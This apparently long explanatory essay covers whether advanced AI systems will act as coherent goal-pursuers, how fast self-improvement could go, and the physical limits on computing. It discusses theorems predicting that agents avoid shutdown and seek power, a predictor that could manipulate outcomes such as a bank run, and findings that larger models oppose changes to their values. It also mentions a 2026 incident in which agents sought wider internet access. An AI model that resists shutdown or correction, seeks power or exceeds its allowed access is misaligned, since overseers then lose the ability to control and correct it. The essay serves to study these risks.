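Here $L$ and $M$ are gambles that give outcome $x_i$ with probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, and $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Suppose a medical system gives a cure a utility of 1 and no improvement a utility of 0. If it considers relief from the symptoms and a 70% chance of a cure, otherwise no improvement, equally good, relief has a utility of 0.7. These utilities determine its other choices between gambles on these outcomes. For example, it must prefer an even chance of a cure or relief (expected utility 0.85) to an 80% chance of a cure and otherwise no improvement (expected utility 0.8).

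The theorem does not show why an agent should satisfy the axioms. Philosophers have tried to justify them with *money pumps*. The book *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money-pump argument as one that describes a situation in which an agent that breaks some requirement pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

Suppose an AI system that runs a delivery firm prefers van A to van B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £10 to swap a van for one it prefers. The firm starts with C. A dealer gives it B for C plus £10, then A for B plus £10, then C for A plus £10. The firm now has its original van and £30 less. The dealer could repeat this a hundred times with the same three vans and take £3,000.

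Similar arguments exist for the other axioms. They are the basis for the classical argument that a sufficiently advanced system would satisfy every axiom, because training, competition or the system's own repairs would remove any weakness that made it lose resources. If so, the theorem implies that the system would choose as if it maximised expected utility. AIXI does this by design, but the argument is meant to cover systems that nobody designed that way.

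### Agents with incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem supports the inference. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but not that an agent will lose anything by breaking them. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill that gap, but they depend on further assumptions, one of which Thornley thinks is probably false.

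His main target is completeness. Suppose the delivery system has no preference between a van and a lorry, because they suit different jobs. It prefers a van with a full tank to the same van with an empty one, but a full tank doesn't make it prefer the van to the lorry. If it valued the van and the lorry exactly equally, any small improvement to one would make it prefer that one, so its preferences are incomplete.

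A dealer might try to exploit the gap by offering the lorry for the full van, and then the empty van for the lorry. The system has no objection to either swap, but together they would leave it with something worse than it started with. Thornley proposes that the system never choose an option it likes less than one it turned down earlier. It would then refuse the empty van because it had already given up the full one. This policy never makes the system act against its preferences, since it had none between the lorry and the empty van.

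Critics reply that such a system has only moved part of its ranking into its memory. To someone who watched it for long enough, it would look like an agent whose first choices had settled which things it valued more. They may be right, but the ranking would then depend on the order in which the offers arrived, so we could not infer from the theorem what the system would resist. Thornley has since proposed deliberately creating gaps in an agent's ranking, so that it has no preference between an early shutdown and a late one.

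### What the utility function is about

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a second difficulty, which is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact history in which it twitches that way and 0 to every other history. Even the owner of the three vans maximises a utility function that values trading in circles. To predict anything, the argument has to restrict what the utility function can be about.

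johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, works with such a restriction. In this setting, each action has one definite result, and only the state of the world at some final time has value. Behaviour can then be inconsistent. If a system fills a warehouse when it could have left it empty, and on another occasion empties the same warehouse when it could have left it full, it can't strictly prefer either ending.

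But the restriction to outcomes is a substantial assumption. A system might care about following instructions or keeping promises, and accept a worse final state as a result. The best reason to expect a superintelligence to care about outcomes is probably that customers want systems that get things done, so developers train for results. This is a prediction about developers' behavior, which theorems about rational choice can't establish.

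Whether a system can be exploited also depends on who is trying to exploit it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker claims that a system acts like an agent if you can't pump resources out of it, and the other would add that it does so only "with respect to you". For example, a program trained against the Go program KataGo can exploit it even though an ordinary player can't. Similarly, a superintelligence might look perfectly consistent to people and still be exploitable by a more capable system.

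### Why most goals favour staying in operation

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates instrumental convergence with a robot that has to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch the coffee if it stops working, so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Different goals can also give systems the same reason to acquire resources. A system built to cure a disease and one built to make paperclips can both use more computers.

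Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this reasoning into mathematics. They defined an agent's power in a state $s$ as its average ability to collect future reward, over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s)$ is the total reward that the best policy would earn from $s$ onwards, and $R(s)$ is the reward for $s$ itself, which the agent can no longer affect. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If it can move between two states and stay in either, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two numbers. With nine such states,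 its power is 0.9.

Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown. Four different rewards can be assigned to these states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of them, so an agent seeking the highest reward should avoid shutdown in the other 18. The general proof also swaps rewards between states. Each reward function that favours the smaller set of endings has a counterpart that favours the larger set, so a majority can never favour the smaller set. In the video game Pac-Man, immediate death leads to one ending and survival leads to thousands. Most reward functions therefore favour escaping the ghosts, although most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

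Turner and colleagues proved this for optimal policies in worlds with finitely many states, but only conjectured that such policies would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the mathematics to many kinds of decision procedure, including ones that aren't optimal, as long as changing a parameter can redirect them towards different outcomes. For a trained system, the prediction still depends on how far it optimises the reward it was trained on, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) states.

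### From useful power to a grab for it

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that they permanently disempower humanity. The first claim does not imply the others. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they also care about other things.

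Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the world is described. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and there are three other endings, about 97% of the ways to shuffle the rewards favour Dreamland. If one objects that any sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, then the number of states is weak evidence of what an agent will want. The original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

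Developers don't pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but think it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad is more optimistic. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

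Thorstad is right that the theorems fall well short of proving the third claim, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do. There is now some evidence for the second claim. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful to them.

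### Measuring what language models prefer

Researchers can also test directly whether today's models have consistent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which each would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They repeated each question with the options in the opposite order and averaged the results. Then they looked for the utilities that best explained the choices under this model:

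$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ (mu) and a noise level $\sigma$ (sigma), and $\Phi$ (phi) converts these into the probability that the model chooses one outcome over another. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and both have a noise level of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time.

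More capable models were more consistent. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle like the one with the vans. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked them open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, these models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

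Larger models were more opposed to changes in their values, as Omohundro would have predicted from his theory of AI drives. But they also gave lower rankings to outcomes in which an AI had coercive power, which is hard to reconcile with a simple drive for resources. Mazeika and colleagues add that none of these results show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

The method's main weakness is that it forces a choice. In a test described in *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could also answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Thornley's incomplete preferences would produce answers like these. However, developers train models to avoid taking sides, and *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) defends forced choice as a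 way to get around that training. We can't yet tell how many of the neutral answers reflect real gaps in the models' preferences and how many reflect trained caution.

Researchers also disagree about whether a single ranking fits the models' choices. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models chose between moral principles, and 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a rank order. Only eight fitted an order that the model applied decisively, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule more often than one ranking with equal noise on every outcome could explain. This does not quite refute Mazeika and colleagues, because their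 formula allows different noise for different outcomes, so choices that follow it can break the rule too.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers, such as how much a particular person would pay for a flight or hotel room. No single utility function could reproduce the answers. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, though, so a model could get them wrong and still have consistent preferences of its own.

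### Whether the preferences guide behaviour

A ranking matters much less if it affects only questionnaire answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models had consistent rankings, which predicted 94.4% of choices that had not been used to fit them. They then asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund either something the model had ranked high or something it had ranked low. Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prize.

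| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. A lack of spare ability does not explain it, because the second result shows that the models could have written better. The models may not have treated an imaginary sponsor as a real consequence, but harmful prizes did make their work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of motives that carry over to other tasks. But they cite earlier work by Slama and others in which preferences did predict donation advice and refusals, so the effect may depend on whether the task involves a choice.

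### Systematic and random errors

The classical argument predicts that when a very capable system does something its developers didn't want, it will do so in a consistent way, because it is pursuing the wrong goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent the errors of current models are. They ran each model many times on the same question and split its average error into two parts:

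$$\text{Error}=\text{Bias}^2+\text{Variance},\qquad \text{Incoherence}=\frac{\text{Variance}}{\text{Error}}$$

*Bias* is the error of the model's average answer, and *variance* measures how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an incoherence of 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average has an incoherence of 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They normally collected at least 30 answers per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, where both had similar success rates.

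Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

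The measure does not fully support that conclusion. For the programming tasks, Hägele and colleagues recorded only whether each test passed. If a model's program passes a test 10% of the time, the error is 0.9, the variance is 0.09 and the incoherence is 10%. If it passes 90% of the time, the error is 0.1, the variance is still 0.09 and the incoherence is 90%. The second model is much more dependable, but its errors count as far more incoherent. This problem mostly does not affect the comparison of long and short attempts, because their success rates were similar, but comparisons between models of different sizes need more care.

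Random errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. They point out that a system acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo its actions and try again. They also chose tasks with a clear right answer, and they expect a badly specified training goal to cause systematic errors that come to dominate as models improve. Such errors would be close to the concern behind the classical argument.

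AI agents still struggle with long tasks. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists drifting goals, distractions and accumulated errors among their problems. But in the July attack, hundreds of agents worked towards a shared goal, so current systems aren't necessarily too disorganised to pursue one.

### Systems without long-term goals

If pursuing goals is dangerous, developers could try to build a superintelligence that doesn't pursue them. One proposal is Drexler's services, each with a bounded task. Another is a system that only answers questions, often called an *oracle*. It could act only through the people who read its answers. However, if its training rewarded answers that led to good results, it would learn to choose answers by their effects, much as an agent chooses actions.

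Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a more specific design in 2025, called *Scientist AI*. One part would generate theories to explain the available data and give each a probability. The other would use all of these theories to answer questions. Like Solomonoff's predictor, the system would describe the world without trying to change it. It could also act as a guardrail for an agent, blocking any proposed action if it estimated that the chance of serious harm was above a set limit, such as one in a thousand.

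The guardrail would depend on accurate probabilities in unfamiliar situations, which are hard to guarantee. Somebody could also easily turn such a system into an agent by writing a short program to list possible actions, use the system to estimate how likely each is to achieve some goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The design may therefore make a system less likely to acquire goals by accident, but it would not stop somebody from adding them.

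A *short-horizon* agent would act, but count only rewards that arrive soon. Suppose that spending ten days acquiring computers would double an agent's output afterwards. Over 15 days, it would produce 15 days' worth of work without the computers and only 10 with them. Over 100 days, it would produce 100 days' worth without them and 180 with them. An agent with the shorter horizon therefore has no reason to acquire the computers. Turner and colleagues similarly note that an agent that cares only about the very next reward gains nothing from keeping later options open. But many of the tasks people want from a superintelligence take years, so someone else would have to make the long-term plan and divide it into short steps.

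Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and his colleagues have studied *knowledge-seeking* agents, whose only reward is learning about the world. In one version, the reward for an observation $e$ is the information it provides about which hypothesis $\nu$ is true:

$$\text{gain}(e)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu\mid e)\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid e)}{w(\nu)}$$

As before, $w(\nu)$ is the weight of a hypothesis before the observation and $w(\nu\mid e)$ is its weight afterwards. If two hypotheses are equally likely, an experiment that shows which one is true earns the agent 1 bit. Watching a coin that both hypotheses describe as fair earns nothing, however unpredictable the coin is. Such an agent has little reason to tamper with its own sensors, because it learns nothing from a sensor that shows only what it has chosen. It still has reason to seek larger laboratories, which would let it learn more, and to avoid shutdown,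 which would end its learning. Nothing in its reward would stop it from experimenting on people.

### How a predictor could gain from its influence

If people act on the predictions of a pure predictor, whose only goal is to be right, it can become more accurate by making the world more predictable. It may therefore be less safe than its single goal makes it seem.

Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will collapse this month, and customers withdraw their money if the figure is high. If it forecasts 5%, customers stay calm and the bank collapses 5% of the time, whereas a forecast of 99% starts a run and the bank collapses 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate, but the average log loss is about 0.29 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, because the outcome is more certain during a run. A system that chose its forecasts to minimise this loss would therefore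 announce 99% and ruin the bank, even if it had no desire for money or power and no hostility towards banks.

Whether a predictor would learn to influence what it predicts depends on its training. In ordinary pretraining, the text already exists, so predictions can't change what comes next and there is no incentive to influence it. The incentive appears if developers train the system on how accurate its published forecasts turn out to be. It could also appear if they repeatedly build new versions and keep whichever predicts best once deployed, even if nobody intended to reward influence.

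The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed removing the incentive by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads. A machine might hide a random 1% of the bank forecasts until the month was over and train the system on those alone. A hidden forecast of 99% would not start a run, so the system would do best by giving the probability of a collapse without its influence. People could read the rest of the forecasts, but these would never affect its training. However, the system would learn to predict a world in which nobody had seen its forecast, which may differ considerably from the one in which its readers have to act.

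## How far can more computing power and self-improvement go?

Any system has limited computing power to pursue its goals. More computing power usually makes it better at this, and a capable enough system could also improve its own design. How far this can go depends partly on how much each increase in computing power improves ability, which researchers first measured carefully in board games.

### Returns in board games

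Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The programs' ratings rose smoothly with training computation, and each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that this gain was the same on boards of different sizes. Jones could therefore work out from the size of the board how much computation a given standard of play would need.

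Jones suggested that each program in effect has a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, and that the program that picks the better strategy wins. If one pool is twice as large as the other, it will contain the best strategy two times out of three. Odds of two to one correspond to about 120 rating points, so on this account doubling the computing power adds about 120 points and increasing it tenfold adds 400.

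Whether returns like these are diminishing depends partly on how playing strength is defined. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord points out that a rating is a logarithm of strength, if strength is measured by the odds of winning. If Jones's account is right, each doubling of a program's computing power doubles its odds against a fixed opponent but adds only 120 points to its rating, so each 120-point step takes twice as much additional computing power as the one before. Chess programs have likewise improved steadily in rating and exponentially in odds.

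Jones also found that more search could make up for less training. A program with ten times as much training could reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. This was surprising because searching for one move takes far less computation than training a network. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might come up.

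When performance levels off, the cause may be a limit of the network rather than of the method. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar laws for Connect Four and Pentago. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the curve these laws predict, and they hardly improved late in training. If the same laws apply to Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached a higher rating with the same training computation. But a larger network also takes longer to choose each move, which matters in timed games.

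### Returns in language models

For language models, the returns to training computation are the best documented. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that the index rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in training computation (about 6.5 points for each increase by a factor of 2.72). For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

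The line has stayed nearly straight over many orders of magnitude of computation and hasn't flattened yet. However, each further 15-point gain takes ten times as much computation as the last, and the index doesn't measure whether these gains are equally useful in practice. If the larger models compared also used better methods, the gain from computation alone is smaller than it looks.

Training can replace test-time compute here too. Cunningham and colleagues infer from a 2023 study by Epoch that a gain of one index point is equivalent to using 16% to 35% more test-time compute. The 15 points from a tenfold increase in training would then be equivalent to using 9 to 90 times as much test-time compute, a range that includes Jones's figure for Hex. This estimate is rough because it combines studies that used different tasks, and their models are now old.

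Much less is known about reinforcement learning, although Genewein and colleagues report that the stages after pretraining have begun to use more computation than pretraining. According to Cunningham and colleagues, scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Outsiders therefore have little basis for estimating how much a tenfold increase in computation would help, or when further increases would stop helping.

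### Programs that improve themselves

A system could also get more out of the same computing power by improving its own methods. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey, points out that researchers use "self-improvement" for several different things. A model that corrects its own draft improves that answer but starts the next task no better than before, while a model that trains on its own successful answers keeps the gain. Some agents go further and rewrite the code they run on.

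Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he proposed in 2003, is the strictest design of this last kind. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program, a precise goal, and axioms that describe its own hardware and what it knows of its surroundings. While it works, it also searches for proofs. It replaces its program $p$ with a new program $p'$ only after proving that:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,u \mid \text{switch to } p' \text{ now}\,]\;>\;\mathbb{E}[\,u \mid \text{keep } p \text{ and go on searching}\,]$$

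Here $u$ is the total utility over the rest of the machine's life. Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and solves ten problems an hour, so its expected total is 1,000. A rewrite would make it 5% faster. If installing the rewrite takes two hours, the machine will solve 1,029 problems in the remaining 98 hours, so it should switch unless searching further has a higher expected total. If installation takes five hours, the total is 997.5, and the machine should keep its current program.

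A Gödel machine, which no one has fully built, can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. If its axioms are true, it makes only changes that are expected to leave it better off than not making them. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine has to ignore improvements whose value it can't prove. The greater difficulty in practice is probably that nobody can write down axioms from which it follows that a change to a large neural network will help.

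In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine, which tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help. It starts with one programming agent and builds an archive of agents that work. In each round it picks one from the archive, has a language model change that agent's code, and tries the result on programming tasks. The agents' score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The new versions had improvements such as better tools for editing files, but the language model stayed the same. The gains therefore came from using a fixed model better, and gains of that kind must run out at some point.

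Testing can find improvements that nobody could prove, but chance differences in scores can look like progress. If two agents can each solve half of all tasks, and each attempts its own random set of 200, their scores will typically differ by about five percentage points. Reliably detecting a true gain of one point would take about 20,000 tasks per agent. The system also needs a test that measures the right thing, which becomes harder to find once the system is better than its examiners.

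### Improvement through data and division of labour

Genewein and colleagues compare changes to code with genetic evolution, and they describe two other routes that leave the code unchanged. In one, which resembles human culture, a system uses computing power to produce a proof, a tool or a set of notes, and later systems start from the result. AlphaZero improved this way. Its design stayed fixed, and each network learned from the previous network's searches. People's genes have changed little in the past few thousand years, and almost everything we can now do that our ancestors couldn't comes from accumulated knowledge. An AI system could benefit from accumulated knowledge and code changes at the same time, because its developers, or the system itself, can change its design in days.

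The other route is division of labour. If specialists do a job with fewer resources, the group can use what it saves to support more specialists, who may make further savings. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book at hand. They leave open how much specialisation will matter for machines.

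### A simple model of growth

In each of these routes, the ability a system has reached affects how fast it improves. The usual model, which Ord examines, is:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,A^{r}$$

$A$ is ability, $k$ sets the initial pace, and $r$ measures how strongly the speed of research depends on current ability. When ability doubles, research goes $2^r$ times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large a gain, so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last one. Successive doublings therefore get faster if $r$ is above 1 and slower if $r$ is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes twelve months.

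| Doubling | Months if $r=0.5$ | Months if $r=1$ | Months if $r=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 17 | 12 | 8.5 |
| Third | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Fourth | 34 | 12 | 4.2 |
| Fifth | 48 | 12 | 3 |
| Ten doublings in all | 75 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |

In the last column, infinitely many doublings would take only 41 months. In the first, progress never stops, but reaching the tenth doubling would take most of a lifetime. The two cases look much the same for the first year and a half, so early growth is poor evidence of which one we are in.

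The value of $r$ depends on two opposing effects. Tom Davidson and colleagues adapted a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones to the case where AI does the research. If $A$ is the efficiency of the AI software, doubling $A$ lets the same hardware run twice as many digital researchers. Because they get in one another's way, research speeds up by a factor of only $2^{\lambda}$, with $\lambda$ at most 1. Meanwhile, the remaining ideas are harder to find, which slows research by a factor that depends on $\beta$. Together, these effects give $r=1+\lambda-\beta$, so progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. With $\lambda=0.6$, for example, $r$ is 1.2 if $\beta$ is 0.4 and 0.8 if $\beta$ is 0.8.

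Ord objects that this model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, rather than of intelligence. It leaves out the possibility that the researchers get cleverer as well as more numerous. That makes it something of a lower bound, but it is much easier to fit to data.

### How long each cycle takes

Ray Solomonoff described an extreme case in 1985. Suppose digital researchers work on making computers faster, and run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continued, the speed would become infinite after four years.

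Something would intervene before then, and Ord argues that one likely limit is the time each cycle of improvement takes. A new model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help to build the next. If a cycle never takes less than a month, there can be at most twelve in a year. If each cycle doubled ability, twelve would multiply it by 4,096, which is large but finite. For growth to become infinite in a finite time, the cycles would have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stayed finite. Cycles of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the $n$th lasting $12/n$ months, would not shrink fast enough, because their total length grows without limit. Ord concludes that even if growth does become faster than exponential, it probably won't become infinite in a finite time.

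Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds this delay into a model that resembles the mathematics of epidemics. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Similarly, a small improvement in AI grows over successive cycles if this number is above 1:

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{\chi\,a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is the extra research productivity that a small gain in ability could bring, $\chi$ (chi) is the share of it that survives review, testing and training to reach the next system, and $\sigma$ (sigma) is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Suppose a one-point gain could raise productivity by 20%, half of that survives, and research becomes 8% harder. Then $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.10/0.08, or 1.25, and the improvements grow from cycle to cycle. If slow review cut the surviving share to a third, $\mathcal{R}$ would be 0.83 and the improvements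 would shrink.

In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress but doesn't change $\mathcal{R}$, so rapid progress alone is not evidence of a self-amplifying loop. There is also a limit to how much spending can speed up the amplification. With $\mathcal{R}=1.25$ and a six-month delay, an initial gain would take at least a year and a half to double, however much the developer spent.

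The number $\mathcal{R}$ can also change as research advances. In one of Burtsev's examples, research gets harder in proportion to $1/(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of the present approach's potential that researchers have used. If $\mathcal{R}$ starts at 2.5, it falls to 1.25 when half the potential has been used and drops below 1 after 60%. A new approach could then start the process again. Several laboratories can also form a self-amplifying loop together when none of them does so alone. If each of two laboratories has an $\mathcal{R}$ of 0.7 on its own, and improvements at either one add 0.4 to the other, the combined $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.1.

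### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues derive a similar threshold in a form that existing data can partly fill in. Progress in AI would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon_{R,C}\times \varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first factor is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve, $g_A$, to how fast research effort grows, $g_R$. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year, so this ratio is about 1. The last factor is the 6.5 index points from before, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computation. The middle factor, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is the extra research effort that one more index point brings, and it would have to be about 15% to pass the threshold.

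One estimate of the effect uses the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Studies from around the start of this period had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it would need.

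A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. If each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, and so on, the total is 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5 times the original improvement. In the long run, progress would also be 2.5 times as fast as without the loop, although it would still depend on continued growth in the number of people and the amount of computing power.

The estimate is fragile because the studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite put yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency for frontier models at 2.5-fold to tenfold. The figures differ partly because the studies measure different parts of the training process. The table shows how the threshold would change under each figure if research effort still tripled every year.

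| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest figure, the loop at Anthropic would already have passed the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point and fall short of the threshold in every row. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

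An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If productivity had doubled over the first ten points and doubled again over the last six, the recent figure would be about 12% a point. There are signs of such a rise. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows how much OpenAI values AI coding but doesn't measure how much faster its research goes.

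Two of the paper's authors wrote in a note for METR (2026) that an acceleration might fizzle out for many reasons, but that none of them had overwhelming evidence behind it. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sees itself on a middle path, where AI makes research far more efficient but people still decide its direction.

### What could weaken the feedback

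As AI takes over one part of research, the pace depends on the other parts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Lines of code per engineer had risen about eightfold since 2024, but new code does not improve a model until someone has checked it.

The computing power needed for experiments may be a harder bottleneck to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A thousand new digital researchers would have to test their ideas on the same machines. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help, but nobody has measured by how much.

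Many algorithmic improvements also seem to help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system's ability depends on whichever is smaller, the quality of its algorithms or the amount of training computation. Better algorithms would then help only until computation became the limit, and a laboratory that automated all its research would soon have to wait for more chips.

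AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. If half the cost of a training run goes to a step that AI can improve and half to one that it can't, even eliminating the cost of the first only halves the total. Progress would appear to accelerate for a while, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest progress where a computer can check the result, as in programming and mathematics. A self-improvement loop could therefore bring rapid improvement in those fields and little in medicine or politics.

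Finally, research usually gets harder as a field matures. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the growth in chips' computing power takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They reply that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many digital researchers at the same cost after about fifteen months. That is a good answer for the thinking part of research, but research also needs laboratories and chip factories, which depend on public consent as well as money. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least twenty American data centre projects.

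### Physical limits on computing

Even a system that overcame all these obstacles would face limits that apply to any machine. Genewein and colleagues list the main ones without figures, but physicists can quantify several.

Erasing information costs energy. By Landauer's principle, a computer at absolute temperature $T$ must release at least this much heat for each bit it erases:

$$E_{\min}=k_B\,T\ln 2$$

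Erasing one bit of information takes at least $k_B T \ln 2$ joules, where $T$ is the temperature in kelvin and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. Today's AI chips use roughly a trillionth of a joule for one multiplication. Even if each multiplication erases a thousand bits, that is about 350,000 times the minimum. If energy efficiency improved by 50% a year, chips would take about thirty years to reach the minimum. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy than this, though nobody has built a practical one.

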